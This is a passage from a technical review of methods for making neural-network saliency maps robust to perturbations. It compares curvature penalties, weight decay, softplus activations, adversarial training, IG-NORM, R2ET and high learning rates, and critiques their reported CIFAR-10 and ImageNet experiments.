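Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, the logits are $W^\top x + b$. The matrix $W$ has one column per class, and column $w_i$ is the gradient of logit $i$, which is the saliency map for that class. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the cross-entropy:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = W(p - e_y) = \sum_i p_i w_i - w_y$$

Here $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, and $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. $W$ stays constant as the image moves within the region, but $p$ changes. The derivative of softmax with respect to the logits is $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $\text{diag}(p)$ is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. Differentiating the gradient once more therefore gives

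$$\tilde{H} = W\left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W^\top$$

Wang and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work by Sahil Singla and others. The formula is exact inside each region but only approximate for the whole network, because it leaves out the kinks between regions.

The formula has a simple statistical meaning. For a direction $u$ of length one,

$$u^\top \tilde{H} u = \sum_i p_i (w_i \cdot u)^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i\, w_i \cdot u\Big)^2$$

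This is the variance of the logits' slopes in direction $u$, with each class weighted by its probability. It can't be negative, and the largest eigenvalue of $\tilde{H}$ is the largest variance in any direction. The penalty is therefore high when the network considers several classes plausible and their logits respond very differently to the same change in the image.

To find that eigenvalue with less computation, Wang and colleagues factor the middle matrix as $MM^\top$ and set $B = WM$, so that $\tilde{H} = BB^\top$. The matrix $B^\top B$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues but is much smaller. For CIFAR-10, it is 10 by 10 instead of 3,072 by 3,072. They find $M$ with a standard method, the Cholesky decomposition, but $B$ can also be written directly, with $\sqrt{p_i}\,(w_i - \bar{w})$ as its $i$-th column, where $\bar{w} = \sum_j p_j w_j$ is the average logit gradient.

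One training step then goes as follows for each image in the batch:

1. The program computes the logits, the probabilities and the cross-entropy.
2. It differentiates every logit with respect to the image to get $W$, which takes one backward pass per class (a serious cost with 1,000 classes).
3. It forms $B^\top B$ and finds the largest eigenvalue, $\xi_{max}$.
4. It adds the penalty to the loss, giving $\mathcal{L} + \alpha\, s\, \xi_{max}$, and updates the network's weights to reduce the total.

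The last step works even with ReLU units. Inside a region, the logit gradients are the same for every image, but they still depend on the network's weights, so changing the weights can still reduce the penalty.

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $s$ scales the penalty to roughly the same size as the loss. Wang and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.3$ and $s = 10^6$ for CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 255. They tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.9 and chose 0.3 because larger values needed more training and did not reliably give steadier maps.

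For pixel values from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues suggest $s = 1$. The scale must change because stretching the pixel range by a factor of 255 divides every gradient by 255 and every entry of the Hessian by 65,025. But the value of a million for the 0-to-255 range is about 15 times larger than this conversion requires, so $\alpha = 0.3$ gives a much stronger penalty there than in the 0-to-1 range. Wang and colleagues advise checking the size of the penalty relative to the loss, which is a better way to reproduce the method than copying $\alpha$ and $s$.

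### The effect of confidence

With two classes, and probability $p$ for the first, the formula reduces to

$$\tilde{H} = p(1-p)\,(w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^\top, \qquad \xi_{max} = p(1-p)\,\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$$

If the difference $w_1 - w_2$ has length 10, the eigenvalue is 25 at $p = 0.5$, 9 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.99$. The logit gradients are the same in all three cases. Training could lower the eigenvalue this way by changing only the constants $b$, which would make the network more confident but leave both saliency maps unchanged.

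Training could even lower the penalty by making the gradients steeper. Doubling every logit at $p = 0.99$ doubles the length of $w_1 - w_2$ to 20, but it also raises $p$ to 0.9999, so the eigenvalue falls from 0.99 to 0.04. In the two-class formula, scaling up the logits lowers the penalty whenever $p$ is above about 0.92. Below that, scaling them up raises the penalty at first.

Cross-entropy also trains the network to be confident in the correct class. Once the network is confident about a training image, that image adds little to the penalty, however much the logit gradients differ. The curvature can return on a new image that the network is less sure about.

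The penalised curvature also has little to do with changes in the map's direction. With two classes, this curvature changes only the length of the loss gradient. A map made from a logit's gradient changes only at the kinks, which the formula omits.

The penalty can miss a large change in the saliency map, as the earlier two-pixel network shows. That network outputs the larger of its two pixel values. Suppose this output is the logit of one class and the other class has a constant logit of zero. The eigenvalue is 0.235 at both (0.501, 0.500) and (0.500, 0.501), so the penalty is the same at both images, although the saliency map turns by 90 degrees between them.

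These weaknesses are inferred from the formula, and networks trained with SSR may not exploit them. Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks and found that maps were steadier with SSR than with ordinary training. One possible reason is that the penalty also shrinks the differences between logit gradients, which may reduce the jumps at kinks. Reporting the network's confidence and the length of these differences alongside the eigenvalue would help to distinguish between the explanations.

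No reviewer mentioned the effect of confidence in the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper. One asked why Wang and colleagues had chosen this approximation over two existing ways of controlling smoothness. In the paper, they justify the choice by saying that this method was the first to give a Hessian approximation for ReLU networks. That explains why the formula is convenient but doesn't address what it leaves out.

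### Weight decay, softplus and a penalty on the whole Hessian

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, work with the curvature of the network's output itself. They measure it with the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, $\|H\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an input Hessian, this equals the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so it is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue. If $\|H\|_F$ stays below $H^*$ along a path from the original image to the altered one, then

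$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x_{adv})\| \le H^* \times (\text{length of the path})$$

where $g$ is the output for the predicted class. On a straight path, the length is simply the size of the perturbation. Because $H^*$ covers the whole path, this bound is exact. The difficulty is finding $H^*$.

For a fully connected network with $L$ layers and softplus units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

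$$\|H\|_F \le \frac{\beta}{4} \sum_{m=1}^{L} \left( \prod_{l=1}^{m} \|V_l\|_F^2 \prod_{l=m+1}^{L} \|V_l\|_F \right)$$

where $V_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $\beta$ is the sharpness of softplus. The right-hand side depends on the sharpness and on the size of the weights. In a three-layer network with $\beta = 10$ and a norm of 10 in every layer, it comes to about 2.8 million. Halving $\beta$ halves it, whereas halving all three norms divides it by 57.

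The bound is far too loose to certify a map. The network in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments has six layers with weights. In one version, the average weight norm was 11.2 and the average measured Hessian norm was 92. If every layer had a weight norm of 11.2, the formula would give about $10^{13}$. The bound still shows which quantities to reduce, and they test three ways of doing so.

**Weight decay** shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, by an amount proportional to the weight and to a setting $\lambda$. Researchers have long used it to help networks perform better on new images. Here it lowers the norms $\|V_l\|_F$. It is also justified for ReLU networks, where $\beta$ is in effect infinite and the bound above is useless, because crossing a kink changes the gradient by at most the product of the layers' norms. Smaller weights therefore limit each jump. The total change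 also depends on the number of kinks on the path, which weight decay doesn't directly control.

**Training with softplus** instead of ReLU lets the weights adapt to the smoother units from the start. But a small $\beta$ alone does not guarantee smooth gradients. A network with $\beta = 1$ can exactly reproduce one with $\beta = 10$ by multiplying the other network's first-layer weights and constants by 10, dividing its last-layer weights by 10, and adjusting the constants in between. Dombrowski and colleagues looked for this kind of rescaling in their trained networks and did not find it.

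**The Hessian-norm penalty** adds $\zeta \|H\|_F^2$ to the loss for each training image, where $\zeta$ sets its strength. Computing the norm exactly would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it with a random vector $v$ whose entries come from a standard normal distribution:

$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v \|Hv\|^2, \qquad Hv = \nabla_x\big(v \cdot \nabla_x g(x)\big)$$

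The program takes the dot product of the gradient and a random vector $v$, then differentiates the result with one more backward pass. Using one random vector per image gave an error of only about 6 per cent. The method needs a smooth activation function such as softplus.

To test the three methods, Dombrowski and colleagues trained versions of one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images. They compared each image's maps with and without the noise using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two maps differ only in scale or by a constant. The results below are for saliency maps at the highest noise level in the main experiments, a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range.

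| Training | Accuracy | Correlation between maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no defence | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.005 | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.6% | 0.34 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.6% | 0.61 |
| Softplus, β = 10, with Hessian penalty, ζ = 10⁻⁶ | 85.7% | 0.73 |
| Softplus, β = 10, with Hessian penalty and weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | 88.2% | 0.73 |

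Each method helped, but how much depended on the settings. Softplus with $\beta = 10$ had almost no effect on its own, while $\beta = 1$ nearly doubled the correlation without reducing accuracy. Stronger smoothing did lower accuracy. Weight decay with $\lambda = 0.01$ cut it to 81.4 per cent and gave a correlation of 0.64, hardly better than at half the strength.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that combining softplus, the Hessian penalty and weight decay works best. Adding weight decay to the other two left the correlation at 0.73 but raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. This suggests that, at this noise level, the Hessian penalty accounts for most of the steadiness and weight decay mainly improves the classifier. The combination also raised the correlation for other attribution methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

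The paper calls the noisy images adversarial, but the noise is random and not optimised against the maps. This matters especially for the Hessian penalty, because the test measures almost exactly what the penalty reduces. For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared change in the gradient is approximately $\sigma^2 \|H\|_F^2$, which is the penalised quantity times a constant. An attacker would instead look for the direction of the largest eigenvalue.

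Suppose a Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has one eigenvalue of 10 and 3,071 eigenvalues of 1. Its Frobenius norm is about 56. Reducing the small eigenvalues to zero would cut the norm to 10, so noise would change the gradient less than a fifth as much, but the worst-case step would change it as much as before. The penalty pushes hardest on large eigenvalues, so training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but a noise test could not rule out a milder one.

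### Low-curvature networks

SSR and the Hessian-norm penalty both measure curvature at the training images, and neither directly controls it elsewhere. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, instead build a network whose layers limit curvature everywhere. They also change the measure, dividing the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient:

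$$\mathcal{C}_f(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $f$ is the loss, $\|\nabla^2 f\|_2$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of its Hessian, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying $f$ by a constant leaves the normalised curvature $\mathcal{C}_f(x)$ almost unchanged, so a network can't reduce it just by shrinking its gradients. A small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by at most about $\|\delta\|\,\mathcal{C}_f(x)$ times its original length.

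The division also removes most of the effect of confidence. In the two-class ReLU case, the loss gradient has length $(1-p)\|w_1 - w_2\|$ when the first class is correct. Dividing the SSR eigenvalue by this length gives $p\,\|w_1 - w_2\|$. If $\|w_1 - w_2\| = 10$, this ratio rises from 5 to 9.9 as $p$ increases from 0.5 to 0.99, while the SSR eigenvalue falls from 25 to 0.99.

This could explain a pattern that Srinivas and colleagues report but leave for later research to explain. The gradients and Hessians of the loss were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, yet the normalised curvature was nearly the same on both. A network is usually more confident about the images it trained on, which shrinks its loss gradients and Hessians together. If that is the cause, a low SSR penalty during training may poorly predict curvature on new images.

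Srinivas and colleagues prove that the curvatures and Lipschitz constants of a network's layers limit the network's normalised curvature. Linear layers have no curvature, but they can amplify the curvature of the activation functions. The design therefore uses three components to control both curvature and Lipschitz constants.

The activation function is a centred softplus:

$$s_0(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1 + e^{\beta z}}{2}\right)$$

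Ordinary softplus causes a problem when $\beta$ is small because it maps zero to $\log 2/\beta$. For $\beta = 0.1$ this is about 6.9, and applying the function 18 times in a row, starting from zero, gives about 29. The centred version maps zero to zero for every $\beta$. It approaches the straight line $z/2$ as $\beta$ shrinks and ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Training adjusts $\beta$ separately for each activation layer.

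Srinivas and colleagues apply spectral normalisation to the convolutional and fully connected layers. This divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, giving the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. Forcing batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, to a constant of 1 usually made training fail, so each of them has its own adjustable upper limit on the constant, $\gamma$.

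The penalty is then a simple sum over the layers:

$$\lambda_\beta \sum_i \beta_i + \lambda_\gamma \sum_j \log \gamma_j$$

The penalty requires no Hessian and no extra backward pass. The theorem multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, but Srinivas and colleagues add the terms instead because the product grew too fast to train with. The penalty therefore lowers curvature but does not bound it.

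They trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The standard network used softplus with $\beta = 1{,}000$, which is close to ReLU but has a defined curvature. For comparison, they also trained networks with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, and others with the combination of softplus and weight decay that Dombrowski and colleagues proposed.

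| Training | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus with weight decay | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 89 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |

The low-curvature design cut curvature to about a quarter of the standard value with almost no loss of accuracy. But softplus with weight decay did equally well in less time, so these results give little reason to use the more elaborate design by itself. Its advantage appears when it is combined with the gradient penalty.

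The reason probably lies in the two sources of the loss's curvature, which Srinivas and colleagues separate:

$$\nabla^2 \mathcal{L} = \underbrace{W\left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W^\top}_{\text{softmax}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (p_i - [i = y])\,\nabla^2 f_i}_{\text{curvature of the logits}}$$

The bracket $[i = y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The gradient penalty mainly reduces the softmax part, which depends on the logit gradients, and the low-curvature design mainly reduces the curvature of the logits. Together they reduced the normalised curvature to 25, far below what either achieved alone. SSR penalises only the softmax part, so it might also benefit from smoother activation functions, but none of these papers tests that combination.

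Srinivas and colleagues tested whether lower curvature gave steadier gradients by adding random noise with a Euclidean length between 0.001 and 0.1 to the input images. The relative change in the gradient was about ten times smaller for the low-curvature network with the gradient penalty than for the standard network. This agrees with the theory, but the noise was very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255, as an attacker might, moves the image a distance of 1.7, which is 17 times the largest noise in the test. The noise was also random rather than chosen by an attacker, so the test leaves open how well the gradients would withstand an attribution attack.

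The meta-reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues asked whether their penalty would also make a classifier's predictions robust. For low-curvature networks, reducing curvature alone barely helped. When an attacker could move each image a distance of 0.1 to change its predicted class, accuracy fell to 37.6 per cent for the standard network and 39.7 per cent for the low-curvature network. Adding the gradient penalty to the low-curvature network raised its accuracy to 63.4 per cent, but the gradient penalty by itself gave 61.1 per cent, so small gradients seem to account for most of that protection.

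Srinivas and colleagues cover only convolutional and fully connected networks. Their design would need further work to apply to vision transformers because it does not include self-attention, the operation those models use to combine information from different parts of an image.

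## Does a smoothness penalty beat other ways of training?

Penalising curvature is one of several ways to train a network to produce steadier attribution maps. Some other methods search for a harmful perturbation at every training step and adjust the weights to resist it. Another widens the gap between the highest-scoring pixels and the rest. The method that needs the least computation adds no penalty and only raises the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

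### Adversarial training and IG-NORM

Researchers developed adversarial training to protect predictions, not maps. It trains the network on the worst perturbation within a budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For each image, the program runs a short attack to find the $\delta$ that raises the loss most, then updates the weights using the altered image. The method is slow because every step of the attack takes an extra backward pass.

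The objective doesn't mention the attribution map, but Wang and colleagues connect the two with a Taylor expansion. For a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$, the largest change in the loss is at most approximately

$$\epsilon\, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2} \max_i |\xi_i|$$

where the $\xi_i$ are the eigenvalues of the input Hessian of the loss. Training that limits this change therefore tends to shorten the gradient and reduce the curvature, and with a small budget it mostly shortens the gradient. But a short gradient can turn as easily as a long one, so only experiments can show how much adversarial training steadies the displayed map.

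Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, put attributions into the objective itself. Their method, IG-NORM, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| IG^{\mathcal{L}}(x, x') \big\|_1$$

where $IG^{\mathcal{L}}(x, x')$ is an Integrated Gradients map of the loss along the line from the original image $x$ to the altered image $x'$. Each score is one pixel's contribution to the change in the loss, and the norm adds up the absolute values.

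Adversarial training is a special case of this framework, with $\lambda = 1$ and a plain sum in place of the norm. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the total change in the function, so the objective becomes the worst loss within the budget. The sum lets contributions cancel, while the norm does not. If one pixel raises the loss by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the sum is zero but the norm is 10. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may control attributions only weakly. They also show that estimating the integral crudely, from the gradient at $x$ alone, gives a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. For a one-layer classifier, IG-NORM with $\lambda = 1$ is equivalent to adversarial training.

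But the IG-NORM penalty measures something different from the change a user sees in the map. *FAR* (2020), which treats several of these methods as cases of one objective, obtains IG-NORM by using the original image as the baseline. A user normally computes both maps from a fixed baseline, such as a black image. In the earlier two-pixel network, a tiny step across the kink moves all the importance in the user's map from one pixel to the other, and the absolute changes add up to 1.002. Integrated Gradients between the two images gives scores of only −0.0005 and 0.0005, with a norm of 0.001. The attack would therefore barely increase the penalty if it were applied to this network's output.

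In general, the penalty is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest sum of absolute loss-gradient entries at any point between $x$ and the altered images. Training with IG-NORM can therefore lower the penalty by making the loss gradient small near each training image, even if the gradient changes direction.

The objective is also hard to minimise. When training stopped, the penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss, and Chen and colleagues suggest that existing optimisation techniques may not have worked well on the objective.

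### Weighting the pixels

IG-NORM charges the same amount for a change in an important pixel as for an equal change in an unimportant one. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, try to correct this with a penalty that depends on the pixel's original score. Let $A_i$ be that score and $\Delta_i$ its change under a perturbation. The penalty is

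$$\sum_{i:\, A_i \Delta_i < 0} |\Delta_i| \;+\; \sum_{i:\, A_i \Delta_i > 0} |A_i \Delta_i|$$

If a pixel's score falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the penalty is 0.05, but if it rises by the same amount, the penalty is only 0.01 because the change reinforces the original explanation. The formula weights only these reinforcing changes by importance. A fall of 0.05 gets the same penalty whether the pixel starts at 0.2 or 0.06, so the formula doesn't give extra protection to the most important pixels when they lose importance.

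A second penalty concentrates the correct class's map on a few pixels and spreads out the map of the most likely wrong class. Sarkar and colleagues turn each map into a probability distribution over pixels with softmax, and measure how far it is from the uniform distribution $U$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(U \,\|\, P_{wrong}) - \text{KL}(U \,\|\, P_{correct})$$

As printed, this term may be too small to have much effect. The scores come from a class probability, so they add up to at most 1, and softmax turns such small scores into a nearly uniform distribution. If the map for a 28-by-28 image has a score of 1 on one pixel and 0 on all the others, the divergence is only 0.0009, while the cross-entropy of a network that gives the correct class a probability of 85 per cent is 0.16. The divergence could be higher for a map with large positive and negative scores that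 cancel.

Sarkar and colleagues add both penalties to the cross-entropy on a perturbed image, and their inner attack raises the loss and the change in attributions together. They compared this method with three other ways of training by attacking Integrated Gradients maps. The accuracies and median top-k intersections for two of their four datasets, photographs of flowers and small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), were as follows.

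| Training | Flowers: accuracy | Flowers: top-k | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 8.1% | 90.9% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 55.9% | 85.7% | 46.1% |
| Chen, Wu and colleagues' method | 82.4% | 66.3% | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Sarkar and colleagues' method | 83.1% | 69.5% | 85.5% | 81.5% |

On the flower images, adversarial training alone achieved most of the improvement. On Fashion-MNIST, it improved top-k intersection much less, and the methods that also target attributions did clearly better. All three defences lowered accuracy by about three to five percentage points on these datasets.

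Much of the advantage over the method of Chen, Wu and colleagues may come from the perturbed cross-entropy and the new inner attack rather than from the new penalties. On Fashion-MNIST, training with only the concentration penalty, which looks tiny as printed, gave a top-k intersection of 78.8 per cent, and training with only the weighted penalty gave 79.1 per cent. Both are much closer to the full method's 81.5 per cent than to the older method's 72.1 per cent. Training a network with the perturbed cross-entropy and the new attack but neither penalty would help to show how much they contribute. The full method took up to 20 to 25 per cent longer to train than the older one.

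### Protecting the ranking

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, argue that smooth gradients aren't enough to keep the same pixels ranked highest. If two pixels have almost equal scores, even a small change can reverse their order. For example, if an attacker can change the difference between two scores by 0.05 at a given curvature, they can reverse the order of two pixels whose scores differ by 0.01, but not two whose scores differ by 0.2. Halving the curvature would still not protect the closer pair.

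Their method, R2ET, therefore widens the gaps and reduces the curvature at the same time. If $I_i$ is the saliency score of pixel $i$, with the pixels numbered from the highest score down, the training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} (I_i - I_j) + \lambda_2 \|H\|_2$$

The double sum compares every top-k pixel with every pixel outside the top k. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, only a curvature penalty remains.

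The gap term in R2ET favours large gradients, while IG-NORM favours small ones. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes every gap ten times wider without making the ranking any more stable. The Hessian term limits this effect because it also grows tenfold. The balance between $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ therefore matters, and wider gaps are little evidence of a more stable ranking unless the curvature is also reported.

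R2ET doesn't require a search for perturbations during training. Chen, Guo and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with a k-step attack takes about k times as much computation as R2ET. They report that R2ET preserved rankings better than curvature penalties and adversarial training did, as one would expect, since it is designed to preserve them. Cosine distance would be a more neutral test for someone who cares about the whole heatmap.

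### The 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10

In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared SSR with adversarial training and IG-NORM. They trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, with each method and attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images at their usual four budgets. The table gives the results for the saliency map under the top-k attack. The scores are again areas over those budgets, and the angles are rough averages calculated from the cosine areas.

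| Training | Cosine distance (lower is better) | Average angle | Top-k by weight (higher is better) | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 40° | 0.51 | not given | not given |
| Adversarial | 0.55 | 35° | 0.43 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| SSR | 0.45 | 32° | 0.68 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 | 16° | 1.55 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

SSR did better than ordinary training on all four measures in this test. It was faster than adversarial training and kept nearly the same accuracy, but its lead in cosine distance was only about three degrees. Wang and colleagues trained eleven SSR networks to see how much the results varied, but compared them with single results for the other methods, so it's hard to say whether a difference this small would persist if those methods were retrained too.

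The ranking also depended on the attack. Under the manipulate attack, SSR still had a lower cosine distance than adversarial training for the saliency map (0.41 against 0.47). Adversarial training had the lower distance for Integrated Gradients (0.29 against 0.33) and the better top-k score for both maps.

A more serious problem is that the adversarial training was very weak, with a budget of 0.25 in Euclidean length on images with pixel values from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that budget shifts each value by 0.0045, far less than one brightness level. Even the smallest budget in the test lets an attacker move the image more than 400 times as far. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training gave much steadier maps with pixel values from 0 to 1, which make the same budget 255 times larger relative to the image. They left those results out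 of the main comparison because they had trained SSR on the 0-to-255 range. The comparison therefore shows that SSR did somewhat better than a very mild form of adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest that stronger adversarial training can protect saliency maps more. They tested an existing ResNet-50 trained against per-pixel changes of up to 8. Under the top-k attack, its saliency map's cosine area was 0.31, compared with 0.93 for an ordinary ResNet-50. That is a reduction of two-thirds, while the mild training on CIFAR-10 achieved about a fifth. There is no SSR result on ImageNet for comparison, and Wang and colleagues don't give the accuracy of either ImageNet network.

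This result and the low top-k score that Kamath and colleagues measured for an adversarially trained network under random noise can both be right, despite the apparent conflict. They counted pixels instead of adding up their weight, and they tested random noise instead of a designed attack. Adversarial training may keep the overall map stable while leaving many pixels with such similar scores that their ranking changes easily.

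The IG-NORM network's accuracy was probably low because it was hard to train. Wang and colleagues found that the method converged slowly and that its results depended heavily on the random starting weights. The 49.5 per cent they reported was the best of several attempts and is not typical of the method. In Sarkar and colleagues' tables, networks trained by the method of Chen, Wu and colleagues (the tables don't specify the variant) reached 98.3 per cent on handwritten digits and 95.7 per cent on traffic signs, compared with 99.2 and 98.6 per cent for ordinary training. These results come from different datasets and networks, so they don't show what IG-NORM could achieve on CIFAR-10, but they make it likely that Wang and colleagues' 2020 network was poorly trained.

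SSR can also lose accuracy as its penalty gets stronger. After 25 epochs, its training accuracy was 81 per cent at a penalty strength of 0.3 but 62 per cent at 0.9. The current comparison tests a strong setting of one method against a mild setting of another. A fairer one would run each method at several strengths and compare how steady the maps are at equal accuracy.

### Can a high learning rate do the same job?

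Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that ordinary training can smooth a network without any penalty if the learning rate is high enough. For a single weight near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature $a$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta a$. When $a$ is larger than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't settle in that valley. A learning rate of 0.01 allows curvature up to 200, but a rate of 0.1 allows only 20. Training close to this limit is called training at the edge of stability.

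This limit applies to curvature with respect to the weights, while attribution attacks exploit curvature with respect to the image. The two are related because the first layer multiplies weights by pixel values, so a change to either affects the same signals. Mehrpanah and colleagues use an existing inequality, averaged over the data:

$$c(x)\, \|\nabla_x z\|^2 \le \|\nabla_\theta z\|^2$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits, and $c(x)$ compares the strength of the signal in each layer with the size of the weights and the signal's sensitivity to the image. Together with the stability limit, this means the largest eigenvalue of an approximate input Hessian is at most $2/(c\,\eta)$, a bound that falls as the learning rate $\eta$ rises.

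The argument assumes that training has nearly converged to a stable point at a constant learning rate, that the loss has second derivatives, and that $c$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the last assumption on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, where $c$ rose with the learning rate. They present the result as an average trend that may not hold for every pair of networks. It may also fail early in training or with optimisers that adapt their step size.

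Even under these assumptions, the proof has a gap because a lower ceiling doesn't guarantee lower curvature. In the proof, the actual curvature equals the ceiling minus some slack. The proof includes the claim that this slack shrinks as the learning rate rises, but less slack means higher curvature for a given ceiling. With $c = 1$, suppose a higher learning rate lowers the ceiling from 200 to 20 and the slack from 190 to 5. The curvature then rises from 10 to 15. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that weight curvature tends to stay close to its own ceiling, which limits one source of slack, but the step from weights to images adds another.

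The proof also leaves out the curvature of the logits. One reason given, that a trained network is confident, doesn't justify this, because confidence shrinks the softmax part of the Hessian at the same rate. The proof keeps only the softmax part, which is also what SSR penalises, and this part doesn't capture the kinks in a ReLU network. The support for a high learning rate therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

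Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from scratch on Imagenette. They stopped training each network at a similar training loss to compare the methods fairly. The sensitivity $\mathcal{R}$ measures how far an attack can turn the map, so lower values are better. The numbers after ± are the reported spreads.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
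|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77 ± 3% | 0.61 ± 0.5 | 67 ± 1% | 0.11 ± 0.1 |
| Explicit penalty | 84 ± 3% | 0.11 ± 0.3 | 74 ± 2% | 0.08 ± 0.1 |
| Adversarial training | 78 ± 2% | 0.21 ± 0.3 | 68 ± 1% | 0.08 ± 0.0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 ± 4% | 0.30 ± 0.5 | 66 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.1 |
| Smoother activation from the start | 75 ± 5% | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 63 ± 2% | 0.07 ± 0.0 |
| Smoother activation after training | 10 ± 0% | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 59 ± 1% | 0.06 ± 0.0 |
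| High learning rate | 83 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 73 ± 1% | 0.07 ± 0.0 |

(Sharpness-aware minimisation resembles adversarial training, but perturbs the weights instead of the image.)

On the ResNet-50, the high learning rate reduced the average angle between the original and attacked maps from about 36 degrees to 6. The explicit penalty did about as well, with no statistically significant difference in sensitivity between the two. The penalty gave slightly higher accuracy but made training about four times slower than the baseline, while the higher learning rate added almost no training time. Swapping in softplus after training made accuracy collapse. Training with a smoother activation from the start avoided this, but accuracy still fell slightly below the baseline.

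Mehrpanah and colleagues call their explicit method curvature regularisation, but the penalty they tested is $\lambda \|\nabla_x \log p_y\|^2$, the squared length of the loss gradient. It acts on the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, and is closer to the gradient penalty that Srinivas and colleagues used than to SSR. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a high learning rate beats SSR, but it does show that a penalty that takes a lot of compute is worth using only if it does better than a well-chosen learning rate.

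The baseline's low learning rate made it easier to beat. Several of the rival methods failed to train at high learning rates, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used a lower rate for both the rivals and the baseline. Raising the rate improved the ResNet-50's accuracy by six percentage points, so the baseline wasn't at its best setting for classification either. Someone who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may already have much of this protection, and would then gain less than the table suggests.

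The vision transformer results leave less room for improvement, since the baseline sensitivity of 0.11 already corresponds to an angle of only about six degrees. The high learning rate brought it down to four. These transformers also used ReLU in place of their usual GELU activation, except in the two tests of smoother activations. A single high learning rate made them unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues gave the final classification layer a rate ten times lower than the rest of the network. (They found that maps built from a transformer's attention weights behave differently.)

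The attack was also mild, with ten steps and a maximum Euclidean distance of 1 on standardised pixel values. A pixel value's standard deviation can't exceed half its range, so this distance is at most 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. Wang and colleagues used a per-pixel limit of 8 out of 255, which allows a distance of about 12, at least 24 times as far. A network could have low curvature within the smaller distance and still have many kinks just beyond it.

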